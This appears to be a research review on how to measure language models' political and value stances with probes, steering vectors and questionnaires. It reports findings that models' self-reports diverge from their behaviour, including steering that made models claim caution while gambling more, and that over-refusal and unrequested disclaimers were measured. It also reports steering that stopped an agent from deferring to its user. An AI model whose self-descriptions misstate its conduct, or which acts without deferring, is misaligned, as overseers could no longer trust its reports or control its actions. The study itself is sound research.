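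Zhang's experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether a direction carries over to new situations. In one experiment, models judged whether 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it label more statements conservative, as if it were judging them from its new position. Steering Llama-3.1 to the left usually made it label more statements liberal, but the effect reversed when Zhang steered 32 heads. The correlations between steering strength and labels reached 0.99 in absolute value, but each used only seven averages, one per steering strength, so they indicate a consistent trend but don't show that the effect was large.

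In another experiment, models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump while playing a liberal or a conservative. The liberal character nearly always chose Biden, regardless of steering. For the conservative character, steering moved Llama-3.1 in the expected direction and Llama-2 in the opposite direction, and hardly affected Qwen. Zhang suggests that models represent political talk and voting along partly separate directions. The instruction to play a character may also have outweighed the steering. Either way, a researcher who measured only political talk would have predicted the votes poorly.

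If political prompts push a model's activations along a linear direction, pushing beyond the range the model has learned should have a diminishing or even reversed effect. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found that models' positions shifted back at the strongest level of one political framing. This fits the linear account, but training to resist extreme prompts could produce the same result.

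### Whose side the direction represents

The labels in these three studies describe someone other than the model. Kim and colleagues' direction and Zhang's both represent the side of the speaker the model is imitating. Tam's represents the party of a text's author. Tam interprets this direction as the model's representation of its user, but the experiments did not test whether the model infers a user's party in conversation and answers accordingly.

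Kim and colleagues applied a probe to each token of a balanced essay on immigration. The probe gave liberal readings while the model wrote the arguments for immigration and conservative readings while it wrote the arguments against. The readings should change in this way if the probe measures the slant of the text, but a measure of the model's own position should stay the same throughout the essay.

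*Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) also derives its directions from contrasting political statements, so the labels describe the text. It scores bias by counting words such as "equality" and "free market", so a reply that mentions the free market only to criticise it would count as right-leaning.

Directions learned from other people's politics can still be relevant to a model's own stance. In Kim and colleagues' steering test, the direction changed sentences that began "I believe that", so the model may produce its own positions with the same mechanisms it uses to portray other people's. But shifting a model's position along a direction does not show where the model stands by default. A direction trained on the model's own choices, such as Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, is better suited to measuring that.

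Another approach is to check which side a model associates with good things. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. When they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer "liberal" also tended to be nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When they told it to respond as a conservative Republican, words nearer "conservative" tended to be nearer "good" (0.79). With no instruction, the correlation was 0.02, which suggests no preference, but the model still tended to endorse liberal positions in its answers. The measure therefore missed a leaning that appeared in the model's behaviour.

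### Steering emotions and scoring political answers

Steering a model along a direction unrelated to politics can change its political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along directions for emotions and had them complete the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter questionnaire of the kind that Ceron and colleagues used. Users can agree, disagree or stay neutral on each statement, and the tool then ranks the parties (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024).

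Steering changed few answers in two of the three models. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers stayed the same on 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B's on 95%. Steering may have had no effect on these answers, or it may have changed the probabilities without changing which answer was most likely. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of parties did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. A few changed answers can leave the ranking intact, so an audit of the ranking alone would have missed the effect.

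This experiment also limits what steering can prove. An emotion is not a political position, so a direction can change a model's stance even if it doesn't represent that stance.

Hollbeck and colleagues also built a direction for moral reasoning, running from following rules to judging by outcomes. In Mistral-7B it changed answers to moral questions as intended, but the effect did not carry over to either of their political tests. In Gemma-2-9B it did not affect even the answers to moral questions. Prompts can have a larger effect. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), giving models a profile based on utilitarianism, the view that actions should be judged by total welfare, moved their Political Compass scores an average of 2.35 points to the economic right and 1.95 points towards authoritarianism.

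The effects of steering with other moral directions seem to carry over to a wider range of questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models' answers to a moral questionnaire. It then tested a direction that contrasts concern for individuals with concern for group cohesion, and reports that the effects extended to questions about values and political ideology. Whether steering carries over may therefore depend on the concept and on how researchers construct the direction.

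### When a probe tracks something other than belief

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examined two methods for detecting whether a model believes a statement. One method trained probes on true and false statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

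More varied training data can fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper problem remains. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Most such statements are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe that had learned any of these properties would pass the same tests as one that had learned what the model believes. Contested statements could distinguish these probes, but researchers cannot label them as true or false. The objection is especially serious for research on stance because stance concerns contested questions.

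The other method avoids labels by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. But the property "most Westerners believe this" also roughly meets that condition, so the condition does not identify the model's belief either.

Political probes can also pick up things that correlate with political stance. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler components, to examine the partisan direction. One of the strongest Republican components responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Which party attacks the administration depends partly on who is in office, so this component may reflect the politics of a particular period as well as conservative views.

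Defenders of probes reply with tests on new material, such as Kim and colleagues' result for news outlets. In a harder test, Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on uncontroversial true and false statements with no persona, then applied them to contested claims. On ordinary facts, the probes stayed accurate under both political personas, except for one type of probe whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. For contested claims that liberals tend to endorse, the main linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative persona.

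This probe fails as a detector of one fixed belief, but its readings broadly matched what the model said under each persona. Even under a conservative persona, the model rarely denied climate change, and the probes still rated many conservative factual claims as untrue. On contested questions, the probe may track what the current persona endorses. Its scores describe the model at the time of measurement and do not forecast its later behaviour.

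Other replies rely on causal tests. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers altered a candidate truth direction while a model judged statements, to see whether it became worse at telling true from false. Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one axis, such as soft–hard, and measured the effect on another, such as good–bad. The angles between the axes under a persona predicted these effects better (0.59 and 0.74) than those under the opposite persona (0.44 and 0.57). This is evidence that the relations between directions influence the output, but it does not settle what each direction represents, as the emotion experiment shows.

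Herrmann and Levinstein also set out four conditions for calling a representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the probe's readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings stay the same when a sentence is reworded, reverse when it is negated, and make sense for combinations of sentences.
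- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the representation works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

Political directions only partly meet these conditions. Kim and colleagues' steering results suggest that the use condition is met, but Zhang's simulated votes are evidence against uniformity. The main tests in the three studies of political directions did not check whether readings reverse when a policy statement is negated, a check that earlier truth probes failed.

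Accuracy is the hardest condition to apply, because no fact settles which side a model should take on rent caps. Researchers can naturally use the model's own choices as a substitute, but the internal measure then depends partly on behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* starts from the same four conditions and argues that interpretability research needs behavioural evidence. A defender of the internal view can accept this, since researchers could train a probe on carefully balanced forced choices and then use it where politeness or trained neutrality affects the answer. Pradhan and colleagues did much the same when they recovered a model's own side behind its agreeable advice.

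## The case that a model has several stances and no single one

On a third view, what a model says about itself, what it chooses and what it advises may depend on different representations. A probe trained on a model's forced choices detects the stance behind those choices, but it may reveal little about how the model would describe its own politics or spend a budget. If so, a questionnaire and a probe can each be right about a different stance, and it is a mistake to ask which one finds the model's single stance. The donation study fits this view, since the models' stated preferences matched their advice but had no detectable effect on agentic tasks.

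Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe a model's preferences as "a context-indexed family of stances, not a single fixed system". They collected 1.2 million either-or choices from five models, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. They asked each question either alone or as part of a task to write a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. In 37% of comparisons between two contexts for the same model and trait, the context significantly changed which countries the model favoured. In a second experiment, they estimated how models trade outcomes against each other, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another. These exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, although the broad order of the categories stayed the same.

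In video scripts, all five models ranked Global South countries higher than they did on average, and when asked the question alone, they ranked them lower. The bare question, which most surveys use, therefore does not measure a model's average ranking across contexts.

A behaviourist can accept all this, but the several-stances view also claims to explain why a model's words and actions differ. The difference itself is fairly clear. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. When 151 people rated samples of the models' replies, their ratings correlated with the models' self-reports at only 0.09 on average. Earlier studies used human personality tests, which might have covered the wrong traits, but that cannot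 explain this result.

The gap between self-reports and behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The two may come from different representations, or from one representation that the model converts differently into a rating and an action. A third possibility is that a questionnaire and a task put the model in different internal states. The explanation may also vary by trait. In Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaire study, some link between self-report and behaviour remained when they were measured in separate conversations for honesty and implicit bias, but not for giving way to others.

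### The risk-taking experiment

Kocielnik and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by steering a model. They added the same direction at matched strength while the model answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it gambled. If one representation of risk-taking underlies both, a direction that changes the answers should also change the gambling.

They used four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two gambling tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards, what each gain card pays and what a loss costs. It then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it states how many times it would pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but bursts at an unknown point, losing everything. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly. For the card task, their score was

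log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16),

where k is the number of cards, so a higher score means that the model is more likely to turn over more than half of them.

One questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 items about personality, none of which mention risk. The researchers combined its scales into a profile that earlier studies had linked to risk-taking in people. In the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race.

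The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways, most of them as a difference of means between a risk-seeking and a cautious condition. The methods differed mainly in where the two conditions came from. The researchers measured each vector's swing, which is the difference in score between adding the vector and subtracting it. As a control, they measured the swing of eight random directions per model. They counted an effect only if its average swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing, in the intended direction. The table gives the number of cells that passed, where a cell is one steering vector tested on one model and one task or questionnaire.

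| Source of the steering vectors | Gambling | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions (five methods), such as a thrill-seeker or an outgoing, impulsive person | 0 of 40 cells | 31 of 40 cells |
| The model's own choices (two methods), with no text describing risk | 16 of 16 cells | Weak; median swing of 1.8, within the control range |
| Task instructions (two methods), such as to flip as many cards as possible | 11 of 16 cells | 24 of 32 cells |

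Vectors from trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as bolder without changing how they gambled. Weak steering does not seem to be the reason, because the average effect on gambling stayed within the control range even at eight times the standard dose. A few cells passed at high doses, but some of those made Qwen more cautious.

Vectors built from the models' own choices showed the opposite pattern. They had by far the largest effect on gambling, with a median swing of 42 control standard deviations, but hardly changed the self-reports. To build these vectors, the researchers sorted game set-ups by how far the model would go in each, then contrasted the high and low groups.

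The vectors also kept only 7% of their effect on the other gambling task. One vector built from the card game changed the card score by 0.85 and the balloon score by 0.12. The corresponding vector from the balloon game changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. Since the model's actions seem to divide by game, the experiment does not show one stance for words and another for actions. The vectors may also represent something other than an attitude to risk. It makes sense to turn over more cards on a board with few loss cards, so a vector built by sorting boards may partly represent how favourable the board looks.

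Only task instructions affected both gambling and self-reports, which makes them the best candidate for a shared representation of risk. But an instruction to flip many cards also contains a simpler cue to give a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve control directions for such surface features. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Neither sentence mentioned risk, yet this direction changed the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the direct command to take risks.

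When the researchers subtracted all twelve control directions, the task-instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on gambling, while the vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%. In a further test, what remained of the task-instruction vectors did not pass the control at any dose. Subtracting the control directions may be too strict a correction, because players take risks in this game by turning over more cards, so removing the idea of quantity could remove part of the intended policy. But a policy of choosing large numbers would not make a model take more risks in tasks where risk doesn't depend on choosing large numbers.

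### Separate directions and opposed effects

The researchers next tested whether the vectors that changed self-reports overlapped with those that changed gambling. The cosine of two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|),

is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, or orthogonal. Vectors with an effect on the same output were much more alike than vectors with effects on different outputs: the average absolute cosine was 0.41 higher. Across the two outputs, the vectors were nearly orthogonal. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so a low cosine shows only that two vectors are about as unrelated as chance would make them.

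Removing any overlap and steering again is more informative. The researchers did this by applying the subtraction used in ablation to the steering vectors instead of the activations. Without their overlap with the self-report directions, the task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on gambling and the own-choice vectors kept 92%. Without their overlap with the gambling directions, the task-instruction vectors kept their full effect on self-reports. The effects therefore did not depend on a component common to both groups.

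The vectors were less independent once they entered the model's computation. When the researchers ablated other families' directions from the activations themselves, the effects fell to between 32% and 61% of their original size, so a vector's effect can depend on directions it does not contain. The results are good evidence that researchers can adjust self-reports and gambling separately, but weaker evidence that the model computes them separately.

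Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector B, which changed gambling, with a vector S, which changed self-reports:

v = normalise[(1 − β)B + sβS].

Here B and S have length one, β sets the weight of the self-report vector and ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and s is +1 or −1. The two outputs moved in the same direction in 91% of cases when s was +1, and in opposite directions in 77% of cases when s was −1. When they moved in opposite directions, the model described itself as more cautious while gambling more, or as less cautious while gambling less.

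The researchers had chosen B and S because each mainly affected one output, so a result like this was likely. How much the models resisted is more informative. Qwen moved in the intended directions equally often whether the aim was agreement or opposition between its words and actions, but Ministral did so 29 percentage points less often when the aim was opposition. Resistance was greater when B alone also shifted self-reports towards agreement. Words and actions are therefore coupled to some degree, but too weakly to prevent contradictions in any of the four models. An auditor who finds that a model's self-report matches its behaviour can't assume that one disposition produced both.

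### Values, ethical frameworks and agency

Risk-taking is only one trait, so a model's stances could still form a connected system. Schwartz's theory of human values offers a way to test this. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built steering vectors for 20 values and compared the cosine between each pair with the cosine predicted from the circle, cos(18° × k), where k is the number of steps between the two values. Neighbours should have a cosine of 0.95 and opposites −1. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, four methods based on activation differences produced vectors whose cosines had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with the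 predictions. Three methods that instead optimise a vector for its effect on the output had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered the target values about as well.

The methods also differed in their side effects. Vectors that fitted the circle better tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, while the optimised vectors affected other values less predictably. Two vectors can therefore be equally good at making a model favour a value such as achievement but affect its other values differently.

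This is some evidence that the model's stances are not completely separate, since one theory partly predicted how 20 values relate to each other. But the vectors came from answers written to express each value, not from the model's own choices, so the circle may describe what the model has learned about human values better than it describes the model's own values. The fit was also weaker in the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, where the best correlation was 0.33 rather than 0.51. Larger models in the same family fitted the circle better.

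Vectors with different names can also have almost the same effect. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) compared vectors for act utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows. Xu and Sun built a vector for each framework in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction. Another model then scored each answer to a moral dilemma from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

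Their test compares each vector with its rival. If K and U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and v_K and v_U the two vectors, then

specificity = ½[K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)].

The result is zero if the vectors are interchangeable. Xu and Sun set 1/12 as the smallest useful difference, and in their main experiment every combination of method and dose fell below it in every model. Ordinary instructions easily separated the frameworks, raising the requested one by 0.75 to 1 point relative to its rival. At the lower dose, between a fifth and more than half of the paired vectors produced word-for-word identical answers. These matches can be identified without scoring, which matters because the two models that scored the answers agreed only weakly about Kantian reasoning.

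The similarity comes from how the vectors were made. Xu and Sun wrote them as v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s is the shared part and d is the part that separates them. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length came from d, so the cosine between the vectors was about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared less and passed the test at a higher dose, so the method can detect a real difference.

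Researchers therefore cannot infer that a model has both a Kantian and a utilitarian stance just because they built a vector for each. They also cannot safely infer that it lacks separate stances, since the models could tell the frameworks apart when prompted. A probe built from the same contrast could indicate a utilitarian leaning when the model is only reasoning about ethics in general.

In the ethics experiment, similar vectors had similar effects, but *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found a shared effect from vectors that were almost orthogonal. Yap trained probes for five traits of AI agents (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference) and turned each probe into a steering vector for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086. Even autonomy and deference, which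 count as opposites in the behavioural measure, had a cosine of 0.03 rather than one near −1.

Yap then ran the model on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its actions were requests for help. All five vectors made it less likely to ask. With the autonomy vector at twice its base strength, requests fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, while other actions rose from 0.30 to 2.10. What the model did instead depended on the vector. With the autonomy vector, it mostly ran code and searched the web. With the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% of its actions were searches.

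Yap concludes that the five traits share one main axis, from acting alone to deferring to the user, but the evidence is uneven. A run gets full marks for autonomy if the model never asks for help, even if it does nothing. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors scored highest on this measure without significantly increasing other actions, so part of their apparent autonomy may just be inactivity. The low cosines between vectors are also hard to interpret because most of the vectors came from different layers. The shared effect is more convincing for autonomy, tool use and deference, whose vectors did make the model act more.

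Yap also found a probe that predicted a trait well but steered it badly. The risk-calibration and tool-use probes came from the same layer and predicted their labels almost equally well, explaining 0.795 and 0.792 of the variation (R²). Steering along the tool-use direction led the model to use more tools, but steering along the risk-calibration direction mostly stopped it from acting.

### Small models, single traits and unnatural activations

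Defenders of a single stance can reply that these results come from small models and narrow tests. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Yap's model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The gambling results concern one trait, and earlier research cited by Kocielnik and colleagues found that people's choices in different risk tasks also correlate weakly with one another and with what people say about themselves. Either people have no single attitude to risk or the tasks measure it badly, and the same two explanations are possible for models. The balloon task is also weak because its scores depend on valid answers, to which the models gave only about 4% of their probability.

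Steering may not reveal how a model works when nobody is steering it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this by steering Qwen to change verbs to the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The successful steering vectors were respectively 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in activations when the model did the task naturally. Edits of the natural size and copying the natural activation into a single layer both had almost no effect. Steering had produced the right answers through a computation that the model does not normally use. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious could also work this way.

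Shih and colleagues did not study stance, and the objection is weaker against Kocielnik and colleagues' gambling experiment. Their standard steering dose was one standard deviation of the activations' own variation along each direction, although they applied it at several layers and to every token. They also repeated the comparison without steering, giving the models the same trait descriptions and task instructions as ordinary prompts. They measured gambling's share of the total effect as b/(|b| + |s|), where b is the change in gambling and s the change in self-report, so 0.5 means equal effects. The median share was 0.15 for trait descriptions and 0.51 for task instructions. Even without steering, then, describing a personality to these models changed their self-reports much more than their gambling. But the prompted trait descriptions never shifted gambling in the wrong direction, which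 suggests that self-report and gambling are weakly linked rather than completely separate.

The best evidence for a single underlying state comes from more capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied three kinds of judgement: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment will turn out. For each case they gave a model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, their formula was

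logit P(yes) = a_j + b_j logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and a_j and b_j adjust for how each prompt relates to the belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a single hidden number, z, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. In the most capable models, they ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, including when they predicted decisions from stated probabilities. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The single number worked much less well in weaker models, so some of the division that researchers find in small models may disappear as models improve.

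But these were questions of fact, and good models may answer them consistently because the evidence in each case points the same way. Value questions lack such evidence, and more capable models may be less consistent on them. In Trhlik and colleagues' tests of country preferences, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its rankings significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, did so in 33. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but a capable model that acts on one belief about a patient's kidneys may still rank countries differently in an essay and a video script.

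## Whether probes add anything to the prompt text and the model's own answers

The prompt text and the model's answers can already be used to forecast how its stance will shift. A probe takes extra work and needs access to the model's activations, so it is worth using only if it improves the forecast. Studies often don't test this. They report that a probe's readings correlate with behaviour or predict it better than guessing, but a probe can do both without adding anything to what the prompt and answers already show.

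### What a second measure adds

The incremental validity of a measure is the improvement in prediction it brings when a researcher adds it to the measures already in use. For two measures, three correlations are enough to calculate it. Let r₁ be the correlation between a behavioural measure and the later shift, r₂ the correlation between a probe and the shift, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two measures. The best linear combination of the two explains this share of the variation in the shift:

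R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²).

In an invented case, a researcher measures a model's stance on many policy questions, fine-tunes the model, and records how far its answer to each question moves. The behavioural measure correlates with the shift at 0.60, the probe at 0.65, and the two measures with each other at 0.80. Alone, the behavioural measure explains 0.60², or 36% of the variation, and the probe explains 42%. Together they explain

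(0.36 + 0.4225 − 2 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.80)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.1585/0.36 = 44%.

The probe is the better single predictor of the shift, but it adds only 8 percentage points of explained variance to the behavioural measure, because the answers already explain most of what the probe explains. How much the probe adds depends on this overlap as well as on its own accuracy. If the probe's correlation with the shift had been 0.48 and everything else had stayed the same, the two measures together would have explained 36% of the variance, the same as the answers alone. A study that reported only that correlation would not have shown that the probe added nothing to the answers.

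### Noise in the answers

The calculation above treats the behavioural score as exact, but a score based on a few answers is noisy. Suppose its reliability is 0.64, meaning that 64% of its variation reflects real differences between questions and the rest comes from the particular samples and wordings. Noise reduces a measure's correlations, multiplying them by the square root of its reliability. Without the noise, the behavioural measure would correlate with the shift at 0.60/√0.64 = 0.75, above the probe's 0.65.

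Collecting more answers could therefore reverse the ranking. Making a test k times as long raises its reliability from r to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), if the new answers are as informative as the old ones. Doubling the number of answers would raise the reliability to 0.78 and the correlation with the shift to 0.66, slightly above the probe's correlation. If wording is the main source of noise, the extra answers would have to come from new wordings. This was the case for Gemma-3-4B, whose ratings varied much more between wordings than between samples of one prompt.

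The same correction applies to the correlation between the two measures. Dividing 0.80 by √0.64 gives 1.00, so the probe would correlate perfectly with the noise-free behavioural measure. But two perfectly correlated measures must have the same correlation with the shift, and here the correlations are 0.65 and 0.75. These figures are possible only if the probe and the answers share some of their noise, perhaps because both come from the same few prompts.

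With a reliability of 0.70, the noise can be independent. The behavioural measure's correlation with the shift then rises to 0.72. The measure explains 51% of the variation alone and 53% with the probe, so the probe's contribution falls from 8 percentage points to less than 2. Probes are noisy too, so a researcher should also average their readings over more wordings, which might restore some of the lead.

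*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how often measurement noise leads to false claims of incremental validity. In its simulated example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. Controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of only 0.40, leaves a correlation of 0.33, as if ice cream sales helped to predict deaths for some reason other than heat. This false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make it more likely, because the leftover correlation becomes easier to detect.

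A probe could appear to add information in the same way. If the answers and the probe are both noisy measures of one stance, combining them will improve the forecast even if more answers would have revealed everything the activations contain. The improvement is still useful to a developer who wants a forecast that takes little compute, but it is not evidence that the model has a stance its behaviour fails to express.

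### Tests on errors and confidence

Some of the most direct tests of whether probes add information concern factual errors, not stances. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) predicted which answers from two small open models were wrong. The models had to recall catalogue numbers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses in one task, and answer multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity in the other.

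The baseline combined the prompt, the text of the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. The researchers then added a probe's score and compared the AUCs. For the multiple-choice task, the table shows results for a baseline that includes the model's full reply.

| Task and model | Prompt and output | Probe alone | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|
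| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

The probes were most accurate on the recall task, but they added almost nothing there. Qwen's probe scored 0.944, but the catalogue numbers in the answers were enough to reach 0.983, so reporting only the probe's score would have been misleading. On multiple-choice questions, the probes scored lower but added more, and the improvement was too large to be chance.

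How much the probe added depended on what the baseline included. For Llama, the probe added 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also included the model's full reply. Removing the token probabilities and repeated answers from the baseline also made the probe seem more valuable, although the combined predictions became worse.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied how an irrelevant detail changes a model's confidence, which is closer to a shift in stance. They wrote four versions of each physics problem. In one problem about a moving object's energy, the versions differed only in the floor area of the laboratory. They counted a problem as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which cuts the probability by about 40% or more.

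For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt. But a classifier based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.727. The 95% interval for the probe's advantage over the entropy classifier was −0.074 to 0.141, so 135 problems were too few to tell which was better.

Adding activations to a baseline of nine prompt and output measures raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the increase just included zero. Even this increase overstates what the probe adds, because the combined baseline did worse than entropy alone, and the improvement over entropy is only 0.045.

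Probes might do better at predicting stance than at predicting errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based predictor. It points out that correctness depends on the world, so a model need not represent it, whereas refusing is the model's own decision and must come from something in its activations. Choosing a side is also the model's decision. But a stance that determines the answer also shows in it, so this argument gives no reason to expect probes to predict stance much better than the model's answers do.

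### Knowledge of other people's opinions

Some of the strongest results in favour of probes come from survey research. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang had models predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions (*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*). Their probes matched the real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. The researchers attribute the gap to the final step, where the model converts its last activation into token scores.

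In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) ran a similar comparison with stronger baselines. The study used Mistral-7B and 169 groups defined by two characteristics, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each group and question, Robbani trained a probe on the real survey answers of other groups and used it to predict that group's answers. The probe's predictions were 22% to 30% closer to the survey results than the model's answer probabilities were.

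That comparison gives the probe an advantage, because its training data included other groups' answers to the same questions. Robbani therefore added a baseline that ignores both the model and the group, and predicts the average of the other groups' real answers. For groups defined by age and party, the average distance from the survey answers was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for the probe and 0.133 for the baseline. The probe may have beaten the model mostly by learning how people in general answer each question.

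The rankings of groups within each question support this explanation. The probe's rankings correlated with the true ones at only 0.02 to 0.07, and those from the model's own answers at 0.06 to 0.11. Given the survey's sampling error, the highest achievable correlation was 0.81 to 0.86. The probe was therefore no better than the answers at showing which groups favour a policy more than others, and both were close to useless.

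This study is about a model's knowledge of other people's opinions, not the side the model itself takes, but a stance probe could succeed for a similar reason. If a model usually leans left on abortion and right on crime, a probe trained on its choices could score well by recognising the topic, without detecting how a particular prompt had affected the model's stance.

How researchers question a model also affects how much a probe seems to add. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared two methods that use only a model's output. In the first, they read the probabilities of the answer letters while the model answered as a typical person from a given country. In the second, they asked the model to write the percentage of people there who would choose each option.

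On a survey covering 66 countries and regions, three open models had alignment scores (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.843 to 0.875 with written percentages and 0.765 to 0.804 with letter probabilities. The written percentages were 29% to 47% closer to the survey answers. That improvement is at least as large as the one Robbani got from a probe, and it required no activations. The two studies used different models and surveys, and a small base model may be bad at writing percentages. Still, letter probabilities are a weak baseline for what a model's output can reveal about its knowledge.

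Letter probabilities are a better guide than written percentages to what the model will say. The two methods gave different most likely options on about 37% of questions, and when a model always picks its most probable token, the letter probabilities determine its answer. The methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer. The written percentages scored higher mainly because they were spread over several options, as people's answers are.

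That spread can create false resemblances, similar to those Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found between base models and evenly divided American groups. One model's written percentages matched Mongolia better than all but one of the 66 countries and regions, apparently because Mongolians' answers were close to an even split. Researchers predicting a model's own choices should therefore compare a probe with the letter probabilities or sampled answers, and those studying what the model knows about other people should include the written percentages in the comparison.

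### Why beating chance is not enough

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether activations contain information about an option the model did not choose. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a network of labelled points and chose between two routes, A and B. A probe used the model's activation from just before it answered to identify which of six candidates was the second point on the rejected route. The probe succeeded only if it was right for two related networks, so random guessing would succeed 1/36 of the time (0.028).

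Over 293 pairs of networks, the probe scored 0.020, no better than probes trained on shuffled targets. A predictor that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice of A or B scored 0.195. Chance was the wrong standard for the probe, because a score of 0.10 would have been more than three times chance but only about half of what this predictor achieved.

An earlier design had a worse flaw, which Sion found before recording any activations. The target in that design was the last point on the rejected route. In all 300 pilot networks, that point had the lowest reward in the prompt, so simply picking the point with the smallest number would have scored 100%.

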